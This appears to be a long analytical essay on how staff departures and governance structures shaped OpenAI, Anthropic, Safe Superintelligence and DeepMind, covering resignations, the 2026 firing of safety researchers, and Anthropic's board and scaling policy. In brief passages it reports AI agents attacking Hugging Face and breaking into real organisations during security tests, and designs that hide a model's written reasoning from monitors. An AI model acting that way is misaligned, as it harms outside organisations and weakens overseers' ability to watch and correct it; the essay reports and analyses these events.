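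The same kind of threat had been much weaker in 2020. When Amodei asked to report directly to the board, Altman could let him go because most of the staff would stay. A small group of safety researchers can embarrass a lab by leaving, but they can't empty it of staff unless its next model depends on them. In 2023 the people who wanted Altman back as chief executive had the strongest threat to split OpenAI, and they used it to defeat a board that had every formal power it needed.

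Formal safeguards can still be useful. Hardly anyone would leave a lab because its risk officer had delayed one model by two months, so a veto over a single release could stand even though the dismissal of a popular chief executive was reversed. But before a board overrules its chief executive on something larger, it needs to know how many staff would accept the decision.

Reuters reported during the crisis that OpenAI's directors had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, which would have reversed the 2020 split, and that he had declined.

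### Superalignment and the teams that followed

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the crisis. Sutskever and Leike co-led the team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years, so the team's share of the total would shrink if OpenAI acquired more. For example, if a lab had 100 units of computing power when it made such a promise and later grew to 500, the team's 20 units would be only 4% of the total.

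Even so, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never received what OpenAI had promised. They were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point.

Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (2024). Leike's departure is better evidence that the old conflict had returned, because he said plainly that safety had lost out to products. Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He launched Safe Superintelligence a month later, so he may have been less confident than he said, but he has not given a public account like Leike's.

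Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that his worries began before November 2023, but that the removal of three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI had more or less settled the matter. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what those colleagues could publish. He estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to 16. He suspected that the others who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

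OpenAI set up a safety and security committee later that May to advise the full board on critical decisions, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024). It also announced that it had started training a successor to GPT-4. The company was plainly still doing safety work, but the people in charge of it kept changing:

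| Team | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | Dissolved in May 2024 after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advising whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | Dissolved in October 2024 when Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Dissolved by February 2026; its seven staff moved to other teams |
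| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

A team's closure is weaker evidence of conflict than a resignation in which the person gives reasons. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team did different work from Superalignment, though The Next Web calls it the successor. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote the goal of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so closing it did not end a programme of technical safety research. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at OpenAI as "chief futurist".

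Leadership changes on the Preparedness team are also hard to interpret. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team because he missed writing code. OpenAI then spread the preparedness work across several teams. Neither man said he had lost an argument about safety, but a team will find it harder to win such arguments if its leader changes every year or so.

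A similar ambiguity arose in April 2026, when the New Yorker reported that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. Hours later the company announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Such a programme can produce good research, but its fellows have no say in product launches.

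### The firings of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The disagreement behind the case was about models' written reasoning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a paper arguing that developers should preserve it.

According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, people at several labs were discussing designs in the summer of 2026 that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel and later helped write a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company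 secrets from the version he shared.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". The company began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

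OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, but does not say what the breach was. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it encourages spirited debate about safety.

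The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

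Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email as the reason. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the problem was.

Outsiders can't settle which account is right. Korbak acknowledges using Signal with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with its investigation, and OpenAI says it had not approved the app for this. The dispute is over whether such breaches were the reason for the firings or an excuse. It would help to know whether OpenAI would have fired an engineer for using Signal to discuss an ordinary technical problem with a supplier. The company says Signal was not the only reason, but it is keeping the others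 private. Companies normally keep personnel matters private, but doing so would also protect OpenAI from criticism if its reasons were poor.

In an earlier, somewhat similar case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the real reason was that he had raised concerns about the company's security with the board. According to thezvi, this case is one reason most outsiders who discussed the 2026 firings believed the researchers. The 2024 dismissal is relevant evidence, but its cause is disputed and it doesn't prove what happened in 2026.

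The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to support open discussion between its staff and other safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but we can't learn much from that because no lab would publicly oppose these things. The researchers also made a more practical request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations.

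Such rules matter even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Suppose an engineer there has noticed a model hiding part of its reasoning, and an embedded assessor asks her about it. She can answer if she knows what she may say, but if she knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, she will probably say as little as possible. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. He is an interested party, but the reaction he describes would be reasonable.

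The three appear not to have sued or been reinstated by late November. When OpenAI published its agreements with four outside evaluators that month, all three criticised the terms as a retreat from what Altman had promised. According to thezvi, Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked why they needed to negotiate at all. On the day the agreements were published, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

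### Moving to Anthropic

Separation could still reduce conflict if people who disagreed with OpenAI moved to a lab they agreed with, as some did. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, within two weeks of announcing his resignation, and led research there much like his work at OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic in January 2026 to work under him. The 2020 split had made leaving much easier for researchers in their position, who did not have to found a new lab, raise money or give up access to frontier models.

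John Schulman is a less clear case. After dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI said that Schulman, one of its founders, would take charge of its future safety work. He left for Anthropic less than three months later, in August 2024. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, he wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had not failed to support alignment research. By February 2025 he had moved to Thinking Machines, which Lilian Weng, another former head of safety at OpenAI, also joined. That second move is hard to explain as a search for the most cautious employer.

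Broader figures have the same weakness. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. This fits the theory that people sort themselves by mission, but most of those engineers were not safety staff, and a fast-growing company hires more people from everywhere. Safety staff have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which hired Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026 to lead its Preparedness work.

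The people who moved could no longer object from inside OpenAI. Schulman was the obvious person to take over after Leike left for Anthropic, but he went there too. OpenAI was still able to hire new critics, including Korbak and Balesni, who arrived after the departures of 2024 and spent the summer of 2026 pressing the company to keep its models easy to monitor. Their hiring is evidence that a lab can still gain internal critics after the first group leaves, though they too were out of the company within about a year and a half.

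### Whether the conflict ended

The walkout ended some of the disagreement. Amodei and Brockman could no longer argue about who should work on language models once they worked for different companies. Anthropic's founders also no longer needed Altman's permission for the safety work they wanted to do.

The argument between Amodei and Altman became commercial and then public. According to To Vima, Anthropic presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative", and Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. In early 2026 Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign that attacked the decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, without naming OpenAI. Soon afterwards Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and Altman announced his own Pentagon deal. Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff. A board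 could have ruled on their dispute when both men worked for the same company, but nobody has that authority now.

The disagreement also came back at OpenAI. The company lost another group of safety staff in 2024, and Leike gave much the same reason as Amodei had. So the 2020 split was not stable on OpenAI's side, by the definition used here. The November 2023 crisis is more mixed evidence, because it was about trust at least as much as caution. What the 2026 firings show depends on whose account is true.

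The walkout may still have reduced conflict, because nobody knows how much there would have been without it. OpenAI grew from about 60 people in 2017 to about 770 in 2023, launched ChatGPT and took billions of dollars from Microsoft, so there would have been more to argue about in any case. If Amodei had stayed, the directors who dismissed Altman might have had a successor inside the company whom many of the staff would follow, and the letter might have had far fewer signatures. Or the executives, who could barely work together by March 2020, might have had the same crisis two years earlier, with no Anthropic for the losing side to join.

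OpenAI's internal records could reduce the uncertainty a little if they show how often managers delayed releases at the request of safety staff before and after Anthropic's founders left. But OpenAI had hardly any products to delay before 2020, so even complete records would offer little to compare.

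## Does the new organisation keep its purpose? Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and their governance

Anthropic's founders left a company where, by their account, executives made conflicting private promises about who was in charge. At their own company, they could settle that question in legal documents before they had many investors. How well these documents protect the company's purpose depends on who appoints the directors, who can remove them and who can change the rules.

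### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In an ordinary company, directors who give up profit for the public good may have to argue that shareholders will eventually gain. Anthropic's directors have more freedom. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

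The law doesn't tell the directors how much weight to give each interest. Suppose two more months of testing would cost $200 million in sales. The board could approve the delay by citing the company's purpose, or refuse it by arguing that a lab without revenue cannot develop anything responsibly. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, protects either decision as long as the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve.

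Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone who fears Anthropic's models but owns no shares cannot. At a private company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic's shares was worth about $25 billion at the end of its first day of trading, so the listing made it far easier for investors to sue. But most people buy shares to make money, and they could just as well sue because the company was too cautious.

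Public benefit status isn't permanent either. Under Delaware law, a board can propose giving it up, and a simple majority of shareholder votes is normally enough to approve the change, though a company's charter can require more. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Until then, the legal form allows directors to act cautiously but does little to require it.

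### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic addresses this weakness by letting people with no financial stake choose most of its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, who jointly control a single Class T share. The share pays no dividends but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees were independent of its management and investors.

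The Trust gained its board majority slowly. Under Anthropic's charter, the Trust was due a majority by May 2027 at the latest, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up most of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business-ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the Trust really elected a majority.

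The Trust's majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps resigned from the board, and in early October loops found his seat still empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust, one chosen by investors, and the two Amodeis. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split three to three over delaying a model that summer. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

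#### What changed with the listing

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares investors buy. The founders hold it through Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven can therefore outvote all public investors combined and choose the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

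The trustees still cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they wanted to remove Amodei for refusing to delay a dangerous model, they would need four of the seven directors to vote against him. Head Topics reports that the Trust elects three directors outright, but the fourth also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If the fourth director sided with Amodei, the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's consent. They could replace the other three with people who shared their view and still lose the vote by four to three.

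The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Amodei's sister Daniela sits on Anthropic's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over its board. The Trust is supposed to check the founders, but that power has in effect made it easier for them to sit on the committee that vets one of Anthropic's directors.

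In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the Trust's power. The details were probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi instead reads the rules for the listed company as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees get votes on certain matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

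If thezvi is right, the design protects Anthropic's purpose better against its investors than against its founders. Outsiders who wanted faster releases would have to persuade people who left OpenAI partly over safety. If the founders became less cautious, the trustees could argue with them, replace three directors and perhaps resign in public, but might still be unable to stop them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, likewise told reporters that the Trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point. By contrast, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions.

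The Trust will probably gain power as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors in one year. But AI safety is not the main expertise of the best-known trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and others come from economics, physics and national security. They look to thezvi like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". They would probably notice an executive who misled the board, but they might have to rely on Anthropic's own staff or outside evaluators to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

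### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and added the business later. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and holds about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft holds. The Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, and the Foundation's board chooses its own members.

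The OpenAI Foundation has some powers that Anthropic's Trust lacks. A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can order OpenAI to hold back a model. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI also promised that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. On paper, this is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. For example, if OpenAI's directors accepted that two more months of testing were necessary for safety, they could not weigh the $200 million lost through the delay against them.

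| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The trustees | The Foundation's directors |
| Company directors it appoints | Four of seven, one reportedly with a committee's consent | All |
| Power over a release | Through the directors it appoints | Directly, through its safety committee |
| Financial stake | None | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Who could weaken it | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree |

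The Foundation is less independent than these powers suggest. After the restructuring, all its directors except Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Those directors would have been checking decisions they had helped to make.

The Foundation also has a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. If a delayed model reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would have $1.3 billion less to spend on its charitable work, whereas Anthropic's trustees would lose no money from a similar fall in Anthropic's value.

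OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of outside enforcement, since the attorneys general can act without owning shares, but they can also agree to changes. One scholar told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because its structure made a stock-market listing difficult. Fortune also described a paper favouring Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, though not on the grounds that Anthropic had resolved the conflict between mission and money.

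Neither body appears to have publicly blocked a model or dismissed a chief executive. The OpenAI nonprofit's earlier board did dismiss one in 2023, but had to take him back when staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat, perhaps in a worse form, because the company's founders also lead its research and are probably among its largest individual shareholders.

### From research company to listed company

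At first Anthropic concentrated on research, as OpenAI had predicted. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million the next year, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first version of its model, Claude, but did not release it because the company wanted more safety testing and did not want to start a dangerous race.

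OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic had given up the chance to be first, which is good evidence that its founders meant what they said. But its restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, and Anthropic then joined it.

Its revenue has grown enormously since:

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
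| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion |

Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* reports that much of this comes from customers who use its models to write code. Anthropic had about 800 employees in 2024 and about 5,300 by September 2026.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, and they began trading on 19 November. It sold $81.3 billion of stock, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and another $26 billion in a private sale. The first day's closing price valued the company at $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or about $1.75 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile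 Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amodei said at the listing that the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

#### Whether investors can push

Ordinary investors have little formal power over Anthropic, and its strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares, but they can still influence it through funding. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If a delay would cause Anthropic to miss a target, its directors have to consider the possible loss of funding as well as the lost sales.

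Anthropic also has large bills that do not depend on when it releases a model. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud-computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $67 billion a year, leaving fairly little for anything else.

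For now, however, Anthropic could afford to wait. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, not counting the money from the listing. A two-month delay to one model would not threaten its survival, but it might lose customers who got used to a competitor's product, and that loss could last much longer than the delay.

Each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, including some options, worth around $23.5 billion or more at the close of the first day of trading. If the share price fell by 10%, a founder would lose more than $2 billion on paper. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, so most of that loss would fall on the charities. A founder who cares about those charities still has a reason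 to protect the share price.

The priorities Anthropic describes to investors are in tension. It warns them that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. But by thezvi's reading, its central plan is for its AI to do a growing share of the work of building better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Some signatories of the July letter on pacing, including Amodei, wanted governments to be able to slow this kind of research. Anthropic may well be right that it cannot stop alone and stay competitive, which would give it a strong reason to do what its founders feared even if it keeps its cautious purpose.

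### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of its later conduct departing from its early promises. In 2023, the company committed to pause if its models outran its safety procedures, even if no rival paused. The rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now says it would hold back if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was high, but it no longer promises to stop without such a lead.

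Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

Anthropic had practical reasons too. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it was hard to know when the pledge applied. Governments had been slower to regulate than Anthropic had hoped. It also thought that one company could not by itself achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable states. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires the company to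 publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger for a leading lab than for a runner-up. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that refuses to cut its safety level may lose to a careless lab. But a runner-up that credibly refuses to take risks allows the leader to be more careful. The new policy gives up the pledge when Anthropic has no lead, which is when, in the model, the pledge could do the most good. That benefit shrinks if another careless lab is close behind, as was probably the case in 2026.

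These reasons were all foreseeable in 2023, when rivals already existed, tests were imperfect and governments were slow. A promise to pause is valuable because it applies when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as that situation became more likely. Withdrawing it openly was better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it, but a reader of the 2023 policy could reasonably have expected Anthropic to keep its promise.

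The change also shows the limits of the governance structure. Earlier versions of the policy let the board approve amendments after consulting the Trust, so the trustees could advise but had no veto. Their appointees did not hold a board majority until April. No trustee appears to have objected publicly, and outsiders do not know what the trustees said in private.

### Promises that Anthropic has kept

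In the same week that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused to drop two other commitments, its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense, which had given it a contract worth up to $200 million, had demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. President Trump then ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

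A judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October. The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, but the designation was more serious because it threatened sales to every company that worked for the military. Anthropic accepted this cost, although it did not object to military work in general and its models had been in use during the war with Iran. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but weaker evidence about its caution over dangerous capabilities, because the dispute was about how a customer would use the model rather than whether to build or release it.

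Anthropic also paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, after discovering that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped training models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards. So the company still pauses work when it sees a specific problem, even without the old pledge.

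These pauses are weak evidence of what the 2020 split over safety changed, though, because OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer after a similar incident, in which its own agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic differs more clearly from OpenAI in how it treats outside evaluators. METR can publish its findings from Anthropic without approval, while its access at OpenAI is much narrower.

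### The people who resigned

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic about two weeks before the new policy took effect. He did not name a decision he objected to, but he wrote in his letter that it was hard to let values govern actions and that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. His account fits the theory that commercial pressure gradually changes a lab, but it also fits a more ordinary frustration with working at a fast-growing company.

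Jacob Coxon's complaint in September that staff were locked in a race was closer to the reasons people had given for leaving OpenAI. A stable split would not produce many critics like him and Jon Benton. Three public resignations among thousands of employees are still very few. Many more worried people may have stayed or left quietly, but nobody outside the company can count them.

The seven founders who will control the special share all still work at Anthropic more than five years after leaving OpenAI, and some had known one another for over a decade, according to The Straits Times. Amodei's decision to leave with people he trusted, rather than with everyone who worked on safety, may partly explain why they have stayed together. The disagreement about pace has returned among the staff, but it has not yet divided the leadership or produced another frontier lab.

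### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, has kept more literally to its original plan of selling nothing before it builds a safe superintelligence, and it still appears to have no product. Investors have been willing to fund this plan. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation. Six months later it was valued at $30 billion, with about 20 employees and no revenue.

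Safe Superintelligence's independence soon came under pressure. Meta tried to buy the company in the first half of 2025, but Sutskever refused. That summer, co-founder and chief executive Daniel Gross left for Meta's own superintelligence lab, and Sutskever took over his job. No public evidence suggests that the two men disagreed about safety. Even so, Gross's departure shows that a company with no product to launch can lose a founder to a company with many products.

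Sutskever has become less certain about the plan. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said the company might change course if superintelligence took a long time to build. He had also come to think that developers should release powerful AI gradually, because people find it hard to prepare for something they have never seen. He may be right, because a lab that releases nothing avoids pressure from customers but learns less about how its models behave in ordinary use, and the public gets no warning of what is coming. Selling models would break Safe Superintelligence's original promise but would not necessarily make the company less safe.

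In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to a partnership that would increase Safe Superintelligence's computing power about tenfold, and planned to invest $5 billion, which would bring the total raised to roughly $8 billion. More computing power makes the research easier but may shorten the time the company can go without revenue. Safe Superintelligence's accounts are private, but a hypothetical lab with $3 billion that spends $300 million a year could last ten years. If its costs rose tenfold with its computing power, to $3 billion a year, it would run out of money in less than three years even with another $5 billion. It would soon have to ask investors for more or find something to sell.

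Safe Superintelligence has published very little that outsiders could use to judge its work. It appears to have released no safety policy, test results or substantial research on how to make a superintelligence safe. It has no public model for others to examine and has announced nothing like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some secrecy is understandable, since the company thinks rivals would copy its ideas. But the safety of its work depends almost entirely on the judgement of Sutskever and a small staff, and on investors whose patience is untested. Its promise not to sell anything will also be much harder to keep once it has a product it could sell.

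### What the other neolabs can tell us

The Economist counts 29 neolabs with a combined $23 billion, but most of them offer little evidence about safety. Safe Superintelligence would account for about a third of that money if the total includes Nvidia's planned investment. Many of the others began with a scientific idea, and their founders may never have argued with anyone about how long to test a model. Yann LeCun left Meta to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves, because he doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Humans&, whose founders include a former Anthropic researcher, wants AI to help people work together.

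Thinking Machines Lab lost three co-founders within a year of its founding. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started it in February 2025 with a group that included other former OpenAI staff, and it soon raised $2 billion. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Klepper and Thompson's model predicts that new firms will be especially likely to split in their early years. The three men left Thinking Machines in its early years, but they joined existing labs instead of starting another one. When a neolab breaks up like this, fragmentation falls because its people go back to the large developers. They may also return with higher pay and less loyalty to anyone, which would make it harder for any lab to keep a team together around a purpose.

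The neolabs are therefore quite good evidence that well-known researchers can raise money and leave, and that some will soon leave again, but they are poor evidence on whether founders who leave over safety stay cautious. Most had no commercial product when The Economist counted them, so they had not yet had to choose between serving customers sooner and testing for longer. Anthropic has faced that choice repeatedly, but it is only one company, and its founders are unusually close.

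## Will a parent company let a unit go? DeepMind and Google

The founders of the neolabs could leave without permission, but they couldn't take their old employers' models and software. DeepMind's founders wanted to take the whole lab with them, which required Google's consent. They spent about six years trying to get it.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Google agreed to the founders' unusual demands that it not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that a board oversee its safety and ethics. But the founders, who had the most reason to enforce these promises, were now Google employees.

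### Project Mario

In 2026, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby published a detailed account of what followed. He interviewed Hassabis at length, so the account probably reflects DeepMind's view of the negotiations better than Google's.

The safety board failed almost at once. It met in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, one of the outside participants. By December Musk was co-chairing OpenAI, a new competitor to DeepMind. The board appears never to have met again. DeepMind had wanted advisers who understood advanced AI and took its dangers seriously, but such people may well decide to build it themselves.

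The founders then sought legal independence, an effort known as Project Mario. The timing looked good because Google had just created a parent company, Alphabet, and was turning several of its businesses into separate subsidiaries.

Under the proposal, DeepMind would have a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Each side would need at least two of the independents to win a vote. If DeepMind's members wanted to test a model for two more months and Alphabet's wanted to launch it, the independents would decide. Who chose the independents would therefore matter a lot, as it does with the trustees who elect part of Anthropic's board.

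In 2016 the plan got as far as a term sheet, a short document that sets out a deal's main points before lawyers draft the contract. Term sheets are usually not binding, and this one did not lead to a spin-off. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

He had a point. In 2016 DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, and Google was starting to build AI into everything it sold. An independent board might have put DeepMind's mission ahead of products that relied on its research. Alphabet would probably have kept paying most of the bills while holding only a third of the votes.

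### The plan to leave anyway

The founders also prepared a fallback in case Google refused. They sought $5 billion in pledges for a new organisation, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was willing to provide $1 billion.

The new organisation would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails with debts. DeepMind's version would also have paid no dividends. Nobody could have taken it over by buying shares, and no investor could have pressed for an early launch in the hope of a profit.

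This form still leaves the question of control, because the members normally appoint the directors and can rewrite most of the rules with three-quarters of their votes. It also makes money harder to raise. Hoffman's $1 billion would in effect have been a gift, and researchers who had been earning Alphabet shares would have had no shares in their new employer.

Pledged money may also not arrive. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, some of it from Hoffman, but says it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise more money.

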